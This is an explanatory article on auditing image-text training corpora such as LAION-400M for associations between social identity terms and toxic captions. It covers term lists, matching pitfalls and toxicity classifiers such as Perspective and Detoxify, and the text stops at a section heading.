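# Auditing image-text training corpora for associations between social identity terms and toxic text

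## Image-text training corpora and the question the audit asks

An image-text corpus is a dataset of images paired with text, which developers use to train models that link pictures and language. The largest corpora hold hundreds of millions or billions of pairs. Their makers collect the pairs automatically from the web, so nobody has read more than a small fraction of the text. Some of that text names social groups (women, Muslims, deaf people, gay men), and some of it is abusive. Auditors want to know whether captions that name a given group are toxic more often than captions in general.

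### How LAION built LAION-400M

The usual example of an image-text training corpus is LAION-400M, which the German non-profit LAION released in 2021. OpenAI had trained its CLIP model on about 400 million image-text pairs but never published the data, and LAION wanted an open corpus of the same size.

The raw material came from Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives billions of web pages and publishes snapshots of them. *LAION-400M* (Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues, 2021) describes searching the archive's metadata for every image tag with alt-text, which is text a web page attaches to an image in case the image cannot appear. Screen readers read alt-text aloud to blind users. Search engines use it to index pictures, which gives site owners a reason to stuff it with keywords, and many owners neglect it altogether. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey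 of the million most popular websites in which 22.1% of home-page images had no alt-text, and 10.9% of those with alt-text had filler such as "blank".

Then came the discarding. Schuhmann and colleagues dropped any pair with fewer than five characters of text or less than 5 KB of image, and removed duplicates. The step that did most to shape the corpus was CLIP filtering. CLIP converts an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and converts a text into another list of the same length. OpenAI trained it so that a picture and its own caption get similar lists and mismatched pairs get dissimilar ones. The standard measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, *u* for the image and *v* for the text:

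cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

A value of 1 means the lists point the same way, and a value near 0 means they are nearly unrelated. For LAION-400M, the builders inspected examples, chose a cut-off of 0.3 and discarded every pair below it, which left 413 million. For the larger successor, they lowered the cut-off to 0.28 for English text and 0.26 for everything else. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) report in *LAION-5B* that the filter still removed around 90% of some 50 billion candidates, leaving about 5.85 billion pairs.

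CLIP filtering tests whether text matches its image, not whether the text is decent, so it can keep an insulting caption that fits its picture and remove a courteous but vague one. The filter also affects groups unevenly. Hong and colleagues found that in CommonPool, a comparable collection of 12.8 billion pairs, it excluded data relating to LGBTQ+ people at higher rates. An auditor of a finished corpus therefore sees only the pairs that survived filtering, which may already have changed how often a group appears and what it appears alongside.

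LAION distributes a list in which each row holds the web address of an image, its alt-text, its dimensions, its CLIP similarity and a tag for whether the image is likely to be sexually explicit or otherwise unsafe to show. According to LAION's *Questions, answered*, the organisation discarded the images after scoring them, so anyone who wants them must download them again from the original sites. Some links stop working over time. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) report recovering 90.7% of the pairs in September 2022. The released files contain all the captions, so an auditor can score millions of them without downloading any images, which is probably one reason so many audits start with text.

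The list can change too. LAION withdrew LAION-5B in December 2023, after a researcher at the Stanford Internet Observatory found that it contained links to suspected child sexual abuse material. LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with 5.5 billion pairs in August 2024 (LAION, 2024).

Developers train two main kinds of model on such data. CLIP-type models score how well a text fits an image, and developers use them to classify and search pictures. Most open replications of CLIP rely on LAION data, according to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026). Text-to-image generators produce a picture from a written prompt. The LAION-5B paper lists Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen among the systems trained on LAION subsets.

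In *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions*, Oh, Park and colleagues (2026) describe model-written captions as standard for training image generators, in place of sparse alt-text, though the images still come from collections such as LAION. The results of an alt-text audit do not apply to a recaptioned corpus, so auditors have to score the new captions.

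### Terms

An identity term is a word or phrase that names a social group, such as "woman", "Muslim" or "deaf". Defining the term is simple, but compiling a list of identity terms is harder.

Toxicity is harder to define. The most widely used definition comes from Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, under which a comment is toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough that someone would probably leave the discussion. Perspective API is a free scoring service, due to close at the end of 2026. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, call it the de facto standard for measuring toxicity automatically. Its definition assumes a conversation, but alt-text, such as the label on a product photograph, isn't part of one. An auditor who applies the definition to captions is in effect judging how people would react to each one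 if somebody had posted it as a comment.

Hate speech is a narrower category than toxic text in that it targets identity, but wider in that it need not be rude. The United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* describes it as communication that attacks a person or group, or uses pejorative or discriminatory language about them, because of their religion, ethnicity, gender or another identity factor. The same page notes that international human rights law has no universal definition. Swearing at a referee is toxic but not hate speech, while a calm sentence saying that followers of some religion do not belong in the country is hate speech and might well score low for rudeness. Auditors often use "toxic" for both, which does little harm until someone compares two audits whose classifiers (the models that score the text) learned different definitions.

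A term is associated with toxic text, in the statistical sense used here, if toxic captions make up a larger share of the captions containing that term than of the corpus as a whole. These captions need not attack the group. A news caption reporting abuse of Muslims adds to the association just as the abuse itself would, provided the classifier gives it a high toxicity score.

### Three questions that look alike

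*SoUnD Framework* (Díaz, Dev and colleagues, 2023) catalogues checks that a team might run on a large unlabelled dataset and groups them by who is in the data, what is in the data and how the two are associated. Three of these checks are easy to confuse.

| Question | What the auditor calculates |
|---|---|
| How much toxic text is there? | Toxic captions ÷ all captions |
| How often does the text name the group? | Captions with the term ÷ all captions |
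| How toxic is the text that names the group? | Toxic captions with the term ÷ captions with the term |

An audit for associations has to measure how much of the text that names a group is toxic. Neither the toxic share of the whole corpus, called the base rate, nor a count of toxic captions can replace that measurement. Suppose a corpus has 1,000,000 captions, of which 5,000 are toxic, so the base rate is 0.5%. "Woman" occurs in 20,000 captions, 100 of them toxic, and "deaf" occurs in 1,000 captions, 40 of them toxic. The toxic share is therefore 0.5% for "woman", the same as the base rate, and 4% for "deaf", eight times the base rate. Counting only toxic captions would wrongly suggest that women fare worse, because "woman" appears in far more captions.

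The answers can also change independently. If a filter deleted half of the toxic captions at random, the base rate would fall to about 0.25% and the toxic share for "deaf" to about 2%. The corpus would contain less toxic text, but captions containing "deaf" would still be about eight times as likely to be toxic as the average caption. If someone instead added 1,000 harmless captions containing "deaf", the share for that term would drop from 4% to 2%, but a model could still train on all 40 toxic captions. Readers therefore need the raw counts alongside any association figure.

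*Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) measures how much hateful text a corpus contains with a Hate Content Rate, the percentage of sampled captions whose hate score exceeds a chosen threshold. The calculation does not use identity terms, so a high rate does not show which groups, if any, the hateful captions name.

### One caption, start to finish

Take an invented piece of alt-text from a shop's website: "Silly old woman shouting at pigeons, funny birthday card".

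The auditor begins with a list of identity terms and searches the caption for them. "Woman" is on the list, so the auditor adds the caption to the set for that term. If "old woman" is also on the list, the caption goes into that set as well.

Next, a toxicity classifier gives the caption a score between 0 and 1. If the score is 0.62, the reason may be that "silly" appears next to "old woman", but the classifier provides no explanation.

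The auditor must then choose a threshold for counting text as toxic. This caption would count as toxic at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.7.

One caption proves nothing, so the last step is a comparison over the whole corpus. Imagine that 400,000 captions contain "woman" and that 4,800 of them score above 0.5, which is 1.2%. Imagine also that 0.6% of all captions in the corpus do. Dividing one share by the other gives a ratio known as lift:

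lift = toxic share among captions with the term ÷ toxic share in the whole corpus = 1.2% ÷ 0.6% = 2

Captions with "woman" are then twice as likely to count as toxic as captions overall. A different word list, classifier, threshold or baseline could have produced another figure. It is also debatable whether the birthday card belonged in the count, since some readers will see a stale joke at the expense of old women and others will see nothing worth flagging. The classifier's label matches only one of these readings, and none of these steps used the picture on the card.

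### Why anyone counts

The main worry is that a model will learn the association. A CLIP-type model trains by moving each image's embedding towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. If the captions that name a group often contain insults, training may place the embeddings of that group's pictures near those of insulting language. An image generator also learns what to draw from the captions paired with its training images. This mechanism is plausible, but counting captions cannot confirm it. That requires testing trained models, as Girrbach and colleagues did for gender.

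The other reason is documentation, which matters even if the worry about what models learn turns out to be exaggerated. Most people who download a corpus did not help make it. LAION-5B's builders tagged potentially offensive samples instead of deleting them, left users to decide what to keep, and strongly recommended academic use only. Hong and colleagues note that developers have nonetheless used such data to train products with tens of millions of users. To decide what to keep, users need some account of what the corpus contains. Díaz and colleagues list what a team could do with that information: filter the data, rebalance it with new examples, tag the toxic parts, plan extra tests for the finished model, publish a warning, or choose another dataset. They add that the same finding can justify different actions in different settings.

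Outsiders can audit LAION's corpora because LAION published them, whereas OpenAI and Google kept the training data for several of their best-known image models private. LAION argues that open release is safer because anyone can inspect the data and report problems. But it also means that organizations that disclose their data receive most of the criticism. The public evidence about captions covers LAION's corpora and a few similar collections, and outsiders cannot tell whether the closed ones are better or worse.

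The method came from audits of text-only corpora. Luccioni and Viviano (2021) estimated how much hate speech Common Crawl's text contains, and *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) described C4, a filtered text corpus drawn from Common Crawl. According to *Dolma* (2024), a paper on another open text corpus, Google's developers later scored the training text of their language model PaLM 2 for toxicity and reported how often it mentions certain identities. Auditors then applied the method to captions, which often give the classifier only a few words to score.

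## Choosing identity terms and finding them in captions

An auditor can only measure the groups on the term list, so a list without "deaf" gives no result for deaf people. Words with several meanings can also distort the results. For example, captions containing "white" may mostly use it to describe objects such as shirts, rather than people.

### Where the lists come from

Most auditors borrow a list of terms made for another purpose. *[Re] Badder Seeds* (2022), which repeats an earlier study of word lists in bias research, covers 178 lists from 18 highly cited papers. Researchers took the terms from psychology, population records, dictionaries, crowd workers, a corpus or earlier papers, or picked them by hand. Crowd workers can add their own stereotypes to a list, and researchers who reuse a list can repeat any mistakes in it.

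The shortest lists are hand-made. Hong and colleagues searched CommonPool with 22 patterns that Dodge and colleagues had written for their study of C4. The patterns cover gender, sexual orientation, race and religion, but not age, disability or nationality.

Anyone who makes a list of identity terms also has to sort them into groups. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025), which used keywords to select training examples for a chatbot, puts "gay" and "lesbian" under "non-binary", although most gay men and lesbians are men and women. It also puts "Middle Eastern" under "white", as does the much more careful HolisticBias list, whose racial groups follow the 2020 US census. Girrbach and colleagues instead give Middle Eastern and North African people their own category. An auditor who publishes only group totals can therefore change the figure for "white" by moving one term.

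Several later audits use HolisticBias, which Smith, Hall and colleagues at Meta introduced in *I'm sorry to hear that* (2022). It has 594 terms on 13 axes: ability, age, body type, characteristics (such as marital or immigration status), culture, gender and sex, nationality, political ideology, race and ethnicity, religion, sexual orientation, socioeconomic class, and a set of made-up control words. The team brainstormed terms for each axis, then added synonyms, antonyms and words that a language model places near them. More than two dozen people, including members of the groups concerned, suggested changes. The team kept dated words such as "handicapped" because people still use them, but left out outright slurs.

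Smith and colleagues meant the terms to fill gaps in test sentences for chatbots, so the list needs revising before anyone uses it to search captions. The 594 terms don't include "woman" and "man", because those belong to a separate list of 30 nouns. The control words include "tannin" and "fitch", which would match wine labels and a clothing brand. The list also includes "available" as a marital status, which could match a shop's caption such as "available in three sizes".

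Pronoun lists are much shorter and cover only gender. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's developers counted four forms of "she" and four of "he" in their language model's training text. Among documents with such pronouns, 28% contained a "she" form and 51% a "he" form. Yet when they counted HolisticBias terms in the same text, "female" appeared in more documents than "male". The developers suggest that writers specify "female" more often because they treat male as the default. Two reasonable lists therefore led to opposite conclusions about which gender the text mentions more. Pronouns are probably less useful for captions, because many captions are noun phrases that don't need a pronoun. Díaz and colleagues found no reliable way to tell the singular "they" from the plural, so they could not count non-binary pronouns.

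An association audit needs to count slurs separately from other identity terms, because a classifier will often score a caption as toxic because of the slur itself. The lexicon in *How Do People Challenge Racial Stereotypes Online* (2026), a study of Reddit, contains 9 neutral terms, 28 dog whistles (coded expressions that sound harmless to outsiders) and 616 slurs for Black people alone. Mixing those slurs into the terms for Black people would raise the toxic share almost by definition, but leaving them out would hide captions that name the group only by a slur. Díaz and colleagues list identity terms, pronouns and hateful terms as three checks, each with its own list.

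Slur lists also differ in what they match. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out*, ran two lists on sentences from web pages. A blocklist associated with the photo agency Shutterstock most often matched sexual words. The most frequent matches from a refined version of Hatebase, a database of hate terms, included "slave", "blacks" and even "married to".

Some auditors match entities instead of strings. An entity is an entry for a concept and covers a range of related wordings, so auditors don't have to list every plural and variant. Díaz and colleagues used six entities for queer identities in LAION-400M. However, outsiders need the same entity system to repeat the count. An entity may also stand for something other than a group of people, such as "heterosexuality", which was one of the six.

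Nearly all of these lists are in English. The main exception is *Multilingual Holistic Bias* (Costa-jussà, Andrews and colleagues, 2023), which contains 118 of the descriptors, translated within whole sentences into 50 languages.

| List | Size | Axes covered | Language | Known gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns by Dodge and colleagues, reused by Hong and colleagues | 22 patterns | Gender, sexual orientation, race, religion | English | Age, disability, nationality |
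| HolisticBias, by Smith and colleagues | 594 terms | 12 social axes, plus control words | US English | Slurs, most nationalities, combined identities |
| Multilingual version, by Costa-jussà and colleagues | 118 terms | 13, by the paper's count | 50 languages | Most of the original terms, including US-specific ones |
| Pronouns, as in *Llama 2* | 4 forms each for "she" and "he", plus "they" | Gender | English | Singular "they", captions without pronouns |
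| Lexicon for Black people in *How Do People Challenge Racial Stereotypes Online* | 653 terms | Race | English | Every other axis |

### Matching, step by step

Suppose the caption is "Black women's choir at an African-American church".

The program first splits each caption into words, or tokens, because a search of the raw string would find "man" inside "woman" and "German", and "Asian" inside "Caucasian". Alt-text is harder to split than ordinary prose because some of it is a file name. Many search tools treat an underscore as part of a word, so a whole-word search for "woman" finds nothing in "black_woman_01".

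Next, the program usually converts everything to lower case so that "WOMAN" matches too. This removes the capital letter that some writers use to distinguish Black people from the colour, although the capital was already an unreliable clue because shops write phrases like "Black Dress".

The search terms also need to cover plurals and spelling variants. The pattern `wom[ae]n` matches "woman" and "women", and `african[ -]americans?` matches the term with a space or a hyphen and with or without the final "s". In *BeanCounter*, Wang and Levy (2024) searched a corpus of company filings for HolisticBias terms and had to add such variants, including spelled-out abbreviations.

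Multi-word terms need a rule for overlaps. "American Indian" contains "Indian", which HolisticBias lists as a nationality, so a program without one would count Native Americans as people from India. The usual solution is to search for the longest terms first and exclude the words they match from later searches. Long phrases can also miss many relevant captions. For example, HolisticBias has four expressions for people who use wheelchairs, and none of them matches "man in a wheelchair".

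Intersections such as "Black woman" can be defined in two ways. The loose definition accepts any caption that contains both terms, including "woman in a black dress" and "Black man with Korean woman". The strict definition requires the words to be adjacent, so it misses "woman, Black, smiling". Either definition matches far fewer captions than a single term does. Hong and colleagues searched 12.8 million captions and left out any combination that occurred fewer than 10 times. That minimum may be enough for studying how many captions survived CLIP filtering, as they did, but it is far too low for measuring toxicity. At a base rate of 0.5%, an auditor would need 1,000 captions to expect five toxic ones. HolisticBias yields 176,121 possible pairs of terms, and most would appear in far fewer than 1,000 captions.

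### When the word does not mean a person

Searching captions for identity terms also finds uses that don't refer to a person's identity. A list of racial terms matches "black dress", "white wall", "Asian noodles" and "Betty White", and a list of religions matches "Christian Dior". Hong and colleagues read samples of the captions containing "white" and "black", found that the words overwhelmingly described clothing, and dropped both from the analysis.

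Colours are the most obvious case, but gender terms can also match text that doesn't describe anyone's identity. Among the company filings that mention any gender term, Wang and Levy found "feminine" in 67.7% and "masculine" in 67.5%. The near-identical figures probably come from contracts, which often state that the masculine includes the feminine.

False matches inflate the count for a term, and they usually also pull its toxic share towards that of ordinary captions. If a share *q* of the matches refer to people, the auditor measures

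measured share = *q* × (toxic share when the term means people) + (1 − *q*) × (toxic share when it does not)

Suppose 5% of captions containing "black" refer to people and 4% of those are toxic, while the rest describe things like dresses and sofas and are toxic at the base rate of 0.5%. The measured toxic share is then 0.05 × 4% + 0.95 × 0.5%, or about 0.68%. This is only 1.4 times the base rate, although the captions about people are toxic at eight times that rate. Ambiguous terms can also overstate a group's toxic share. *Beyond Reward Hacking* lists "mature" as a word for middle age, but on the web it is also a category of pornography.

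*ROBBIE* (2023), a bias study of language models, keeps ambiguous terms on the grounds that differences in their relative frequency between datasets are still informative. This reasoning is reasonable if the mix of meanings is similar in each dataset, but it doesn't help an auditor comparing "black" with "Muslim" within one corpus, because the two words have very different values of *q*.

Auditors have several ways to reduce the problem, and each has a cost:

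- **Dropping the term.** Wang and Levy removed "straight", "white", "Black", "bi", "pan", "ace" and "poly". This is cheap and honest, but it leaves an audit of racism without the commonest English word for Black people.
- **Requiring a noun for a person.** For *The Pile* (2021), a paper on an open text corpus, the developers searched for phrases such as "black man" and "white woman". The words around these phrases were negative on average for every racial group, and the developers suspect that news reports describing suspects are one reason. The phrases do find people, but perhaps too many of them are in crime stories.
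- **Looking at nearby words.** *AskDoc* (2025), a study of medical questions posted online, accepts a racial term only near a mention of the writer's gender, within a window of ten words on each side. This excludes many cases like "white discharge", and it suits posts that open with something like "33/F black". It would do little for captions, since ten words often cover the whole text, and in "woman in white dress" the colour is two words from the woman.
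- **Checking the picture.** Girrbach and colleagues retrieved images from LAION-400M by racial and ethnic keywords in the alt-text, then kept an image only if three AI models all assigned the person to the group that the keyword suggested. Noodles don't survive this test. Neither do people who don't look the way the models expect.
- **Reading the captions.** *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning* (2021) describes a manual check of captions with ambiguous words such as "white" and "black". Nobody can do that for 400 million captions, but an auditor can read 200 per term and publish the estimate of *q*.

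Reading a sample seems the least an auditor should do, because it shows which terms are usable before anyone interprets their scores.

### What no list catches

People often leave a group unnamed when they regard it as the default. *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning* found that human annotators mentioned race in their captions for 0.54% of people who appeared Black and 0.03% of those who appeared white, an 18-fold difference. When they did call someone white, the caption also mentioned a person of another race 26.9% of the time. *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions* (2017) reports a similar habit in Dutch and German, with a few exceptions.

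A search for "white woman" therefore finds unusual captions, whose writers had a reason to mention race. The toxic share of these captions is a poor guide to how captions in the corpus describe white women in general, and a poor baseline for "Black woman". But the exact rates may not apply to alt-text, because both studies used descriptions that people wrote for researchers, whereas a stock-photo site may mention race so that customers can find the picture.

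Coded language is hard for the opposite reason, because its words are common in ordinary captions. The dog whistles in *How Do People Challenge Racial Stereotypes Online* include "urban", "jogger" and "13%". An audit that omits these terms misses some contempt for Black people, but searching for them also returns many unrelated captions, such as those describing city skylines or running shoes.

Terms also change in meaning and acceptability. Díaz and colleagues call "transsexual" generally derogatory, yet it may be a neutral description on an old web page. Smith and colleagues note that some words are offensive when outsiders use them but preferred by members of the group. A list of currently polite terms will miss captions that use older ones, but adding the older terms will bring in both dated usage and deliberate insults. Auditors may not be able to tell from the caption alone who wrote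 it or when.

The largest gap is probably language. In a sample of 100,000 CommonPool captions, Hong and colleagues' software identified only 35.5% as English. CLIP filtering kept 48% of the English captions and 30% of all captions, so English made up about 57% of what remained. An English term list therefore misses most of the raw captions and more than two fifths of the filtered ones. It also produces false matches in other languages, such as the German word "man", which means "one" (as in "one never knows").

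Translating the list word by word doesn't solve this. Costa-jussà and colleagues translated whole sentences because languages differ in vocabulary and grammar. English "alcoholic", for instance, becomes "alcohólico" or "alcohólica" in Spanish, so a search for one form finds only men or only women. They also dropped terms that make sense mainly in the United States, such as "Cuban-American". But they chose their 118 descriptors to test translation software, picking 44 because the translations tended to come out toxic, 45 because the translations were unstable, and 29 at random. Tan, Hansanti and colleagues (2024) extended the work in *Towards Massive Multilingual Holistic Bias* but concede that many identity terms are certainly missing. Even a perfect translation would keep the original list's American categories. HolisticBias has no terms for caste, for example, which an audit of Hindi captions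 would almost certainly need.

### Named people in place of group terms

A caption such as "Serena Williams at Wimbledon" contains no identity term, but a program can look up who she is. Stranisci and Hardmeier used this approach on web pages. They first compiled records of 10.8 million people from Wikidata, the public database linked to Wikipedia, including details such as gender, country of birth and ethnic minority. Then, in samples of about 100,000 English web pages, they used software to mark every personal name and search Wikipedia for a matching article, discarding poor matches. They followed each remaining article to its Wikidata entry and kept the entry if it was among their 10.8 million.

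An average sample yielded 128,025 mentions, of which 67% were of Western men, 17% of Western women, 12% of post-colonial men and 4% of post-colonial women. Stranisci and Hardmeier classify people as post-colonial if, broadly, they come from formerly colonised countries or belong to minorities such as African Americans. The researchers used this data to test which groups' mentions toxicity filters remove. An auditor could use the same method to calculate, for each group, what share of the captions naming its members is toxic.

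The main advantage of searching for named people is that it finds members of groups that writers treat as the default and so rarely label. Hardly anyone writes "Western man", but the method found more than 85,000 mentions of Western men per sample. It also avoids false matches such as "black dress", because it counts only people with Wikidata entries.

However, this method measures how the web writes about well-known people, who may not be typical of their groups. Captions about Serena Williams, for example, describe a famous athlete, and most Black women are not famous athletes. If the well-known women in a corpus are more often actors or models than the well-known men, a gap in toxicity may partly reflect how people write about those jobs. The method also misses anyone without a Wikidata entry, and Wikidata leans towards men and Westerners. Stranisci and Hardmeier acknowledge that they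 miss pronouns and words for nationalities, and that they preferred precision (few wrong links) to recall (few missed people). Named people can supplement a term list but cannot replace it, because this method would never find an insult aimed at Muslims in general, which names no individual.

### Whether to fix the list

Díaz and colleagues deliberately give no official list of identities. They argue that social identity is unstable and that its signs depend on place. For example, a Hispanic surname may point to Latin America or to the Philippines. They add that a list of disability terms written today would differ from one written 30 years ago. An official list would reflect only one country's categories at one time, and auditors elsewhere would probably still use it because it was official.

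The argument for a shared list is that it makes audits comparable. If one audit searches for 22 patterns and another for 594 terms, nobody can tell whether their results differ because of the corpora or because of the lists. Hong and colleagues admitted that the patterns from Dodge and colleagues were far from comprehensive, but kept them to compare their results with those for C4. Smith and colleagues argue that without a list, nobody can check which groups a researcher left out. They hoped that HolisticBias would make methods more standard, but also called it a "living" list open to additions. Those aims conflict unless each audit states which version of the list it used.

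A shared list doesn't guarantee comparable results either. Wang and Levy modelled their count on *Llama 2*'s, and both counts started from HolisticBias. But Wang and Levy removed seven ambiguous terms and added spelling variants. Meta's developers say they removed "a few terms" from their published top five on each axis, and name only "straight", "white" and "black".

Díaz and colleagues are right that no list suits every place and period, but a fixed list is still useful if it isn't the only one. An auditor can run a numbered version of a common list for comparison, and add a local list written with people from the groups concerned. If the auditor publishes the exact patterns and the result for each term, as well as the group totals, a reader who thinks "Middle Eastern" does not belong under "white" can move it and recalculate.

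## Scoring captions for toxicity

Most tools that auditors use to score captions come from comment moderation or social media research, and their definitions of toxicity differ.

### Word blocklists

The simplest tool is a blocklist, a list of offensive words. A program flags any text that contains one of them, or enough of them. *WebCode2M* (2024), a dataset of web pages, used two lists of "bad words" from GitHub and set the cut-off by trying values on the first batch of data. A blocklist has no training data or annotators, so its definition of toxicity is the judgement of whoever compiled it. Unlike with the other tools, anyone can see why it flagged a caption. But a typical list will flag a harmless caption about a cock on a farm and miss "go back where you came from", which contains no offensive word.

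*What's In My Big Data?* (2023) compares a classifier with a word taxonomy, which is a blocklist sorted into categories, on ten corpora. On LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B, the classifier flagged 1.09% of captions and the taxonomy 0.89%, though they may not have flagged the same captions. On C4 the figures were 5.75% and 0.01%, probably because C4's makers had already deleted pages containing blocklisted words. On S2ORC, a corpus of academic papers, the taxonomy flagged more than the classifier (16.55% against 10.52%).

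The taxonomy does have one advantage over a single toxicity score for auditing identity terms, because it separates offensive words for minorities from harmless ones. LAION-2B-en contained 2.69 million matches for the offensive words and 182 million for the harmless ones.

### Perspective API and Detoxify

Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched Perspective API in 2017 to score online comments. In *A New Generation of Perspective API*, Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022) describe how they built a later version of its model. They first trained it on web pages and on about 4.6 billion messages and comments, mostly from online forums. They then trained it on 38 million records that human annotators had labelled for toxicity. These records were derived from text that clients had sent to Perspective, and they cover many languages, but most are in English.

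Perspective returns a toxicity score from 0 to 1 and separate scores for insults, threats, identity attacks and other categories. Its public definition of a toxic comment is one that is both rude and likely to drive people out of a discussion. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the instructions to annotators required only one of these conditions, so the model learned a looser definition than the public one. They also question whether toxic comments drive people away at all, citing an experiment in which removing toxic posts from social media feeds led people to spend less time on them.

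Detoxify is the most popular free alternative, and auditors can download it and run it themselves. The content-moderation company Unitary built it using data from Jigsaw's three public competitions. Unitary's model card, *unbiased toxic roberta*, lists three versions. "Original" was trained on Wikipedia comments, "unbiased" on Civil Comments (a collection of comments on news sites), and "multilingual" on both.

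According to Scientific American's *How AI Is Learning to Identify Toxic Online Content*, up to ten annotators usually rated each comment as "very toxic", "toxic", "not toxic" or "hard to say", though some comments had thousands of raters. The definition of "toxic" was close to Perspective's, but the comment only had to be "somewhat likely" to make the annotator leave a discussion. Like Perspective, Detoxify scores narrower categories such as threats and insults, and its "unbiased" version also scores sexually explicit text.

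Detoxify's "original" version has an AUC of 0.986 on Wikipedia comments, meaning that a randomly chosen toxic comment has a 98.6% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. This is close to perfect, but the test comments are the same kind of text the model was trained on. Unitary warns that Detoxify is likely to score comments containing swear words as toxic, whatever the author meant, and that the copies on Hugging Face give different results from those in Detoxify's own library. To repeat an audit that used Detoxify, a reader therefore needs to know which version it used and where that version came from.

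The threshold for treating a caption as toxic varies between projects. *DataComp* (2023), which produced CommonPool, discarded a caption if any Detoxify category scored above 0.1. *From Pixels to Prose* (2024) uses 0.2, and *Understanding and Mitigating Toxicity in Image-Text Pretraining Datasets* (2025) counts only captions that score above 0.8 as toxic.

### Models that look for hate speech

Birhane and colleagues scored LAION's alt-text with pysentimiento, a free toolkit for analysing social media posts. Pérez, Giudici and Luque (2021) introduced the toolkit in *pysentimiento* for sentiment and emotion analysis, and planned to add hate speech detection later. According to its model card, *Hate Speech detection in English*, the toolkit's English hate speech model is based on BERTweet, a language model trained entirely on tweets. The developers then trained it on data from HatEval, a 2019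 research competition.

Basile, Bosco and colleagues (2019) describe that data in *SemEval-2019 Task 5*. It consists of 19,600 tweets, 13,000 in English and the rest in Spanish. They collected the tweets by following likely victims of abuse, downloading the histories of known haters, and searching for words such as "refugee", "migrant" and "bitch". At least three crowd workers and two experts labelled each tweet, and the majority decided the final label. The first question was whether the tweet contained hate speech against women or immigrants. Hate speech against other groups did not count.

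This seriously limits an audit that compares groups. Under those instructions, a tweet abusing gay men or deaf people, but neither women nor immigrants, would get the label "not hateful". The model may still give such text a high score because abuse of different groups shares a vocabulary, but it was not trained to do so. If an audit with pysentimiento finds less hate in captions containing "deaf" than in captions containing "woman", the difference may simply reflect the training data.

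The model returns three scores: hateful, targeted and aggressive. In HatEval, a targeted tweet is one aimed at a specific individual, and hatred of a whole group counts as untargeted. Birhane and colleagues instead describe the targeted score as showing whether the text is about people in general or a specific group, such as women or immigrants. The scores of two captions they took from LAION-400M fit the HatEval meaning. A headline complaining that government money will go to illegal immigrants scored 0.902 for hateful but only 0.024 for targeted, while a caption about one "slave" and an angry mistress scored 0.967 for hateful and 0.891 for targeted.

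The targeted score may also depend on which group the text is about. Among the hateful English tweets used for training, 65% of those about women were aimed at an individual, compared with 6% of those about immigrants. An auditor looking for hostility toward groups should probably ignore this score.

HatEval was also a hard task. The best English entry scored 0.651 on a version of F1, which combines the share of a system's flags that are correct with the share of hateful text it finds. A perfect score is 1. Later models, including pysentimiento's, may do better, but they were trained on the same labels.

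Several other hate-speech models were also trained on HatEval. *TweetNLP* (2022) describes a toolkit that includes one of them, so it would not be an independent check on pysentimiento. Researchers built HateBERT by further training a language model on posts from Reddit communities banned for abuse or hate, then fine-tuning it on labelled datasets that included HatEval.

ToxiGen used the language model GPT-3 to write roughly 274,000 toxic and harmless statements about 13 minority groups, then trained classifiers on them. The toxic statements mostly avoid slurs and swearing, so these classifiers should be better at recognising contempt expressed politely. They cover far more groups than HatEval, but they were trained on full sentences written by a machine.

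### Language models as judges

An auditor can also ask a general-purpose language model whether a caption fits a written definition of toxicity. Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023), in *Critical Perspectives*, tried this with GPT-3 as a low-effort comparison for Perspective, giving it either no examples or a few. They tested both on deliberately difficult texts and found that Perspective had serious weaknesses in several categories of toxicity.

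Prompting a model is useful for a caption audit because the auditor can define toxicity to suit captions. For example, the auditor might instruct the model to judge whether a caption demeans the people it names, and not to count news reports of abuse. No other tool in this section accepts such an instruction. The model can also give a reason for its judgement, although a plausible reason doesn't make the judgement correct.

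The count can also depend on the prompt's wording and the model's training data. Hartmann and colleagues note that developers have used Perspective to filter the training data of language models, so a model used as a judge may have seen little of the text that Perspective wrongly removes.

*Understanding and Mitigating Toxicity in Image-Text Pretraining Datasets* applied a second check to flagged images but not to captions. An image-safety model flagged 7,600 images and generated a reason for each. The language model Command R+ was then used to check those reasons, which reduced the total to 7,111. A Detoxify model alone flagged 892 captions.

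### What a hundred million captions would cost

The costs below are rough illustrations. They assume that one graphics processor (GPU) scores 1,000 captions a second with a small classifier, and that a language model processes 300 tokens per caption, including the instructions, at $0.10 per million tokens. Perspective responds in about 100 milliseconds.

| Tool | What a high score estimates | Languages | 100 million captions |
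|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | A listed word is present | Any with a list | Hours at most on an ordinary computer |
| Perspective API | Readers would find the comment rude or leave | 18 | No fee, but 116 days at one request at a time |
| Detoxify | Much the same, learned from public data | English, or 7 in the multilingual version | 28 hours on one GPU |
| pysentimiento | Hate against women or immigrants | English; the toolkit also supports Spanish, Italian and Portuguese | 28 hours on one GPU |
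| HateBERT and ToxiGen models | Abuse, or contempt for one of 13 groups | English | 28 hours on one GPU |
| Language model as judge | Whatever the prompt defines | Depends on the model | $3,000 |

*Dolma* describes a toxicity classifier light enough to run on ordinary processors. It was trained with fastText on Jigsaw's Wikipedia comments and used to remove toxic text from a corpus of three trillion tokens.

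Most research groups can afford the computing at these rates, though scoring all of LAION-2B-en on one GPU would take more than three weeks. Birhane and colleagues scored a sample of 16 million captions from two corpora, citing limited computing power.

### From comments to captions

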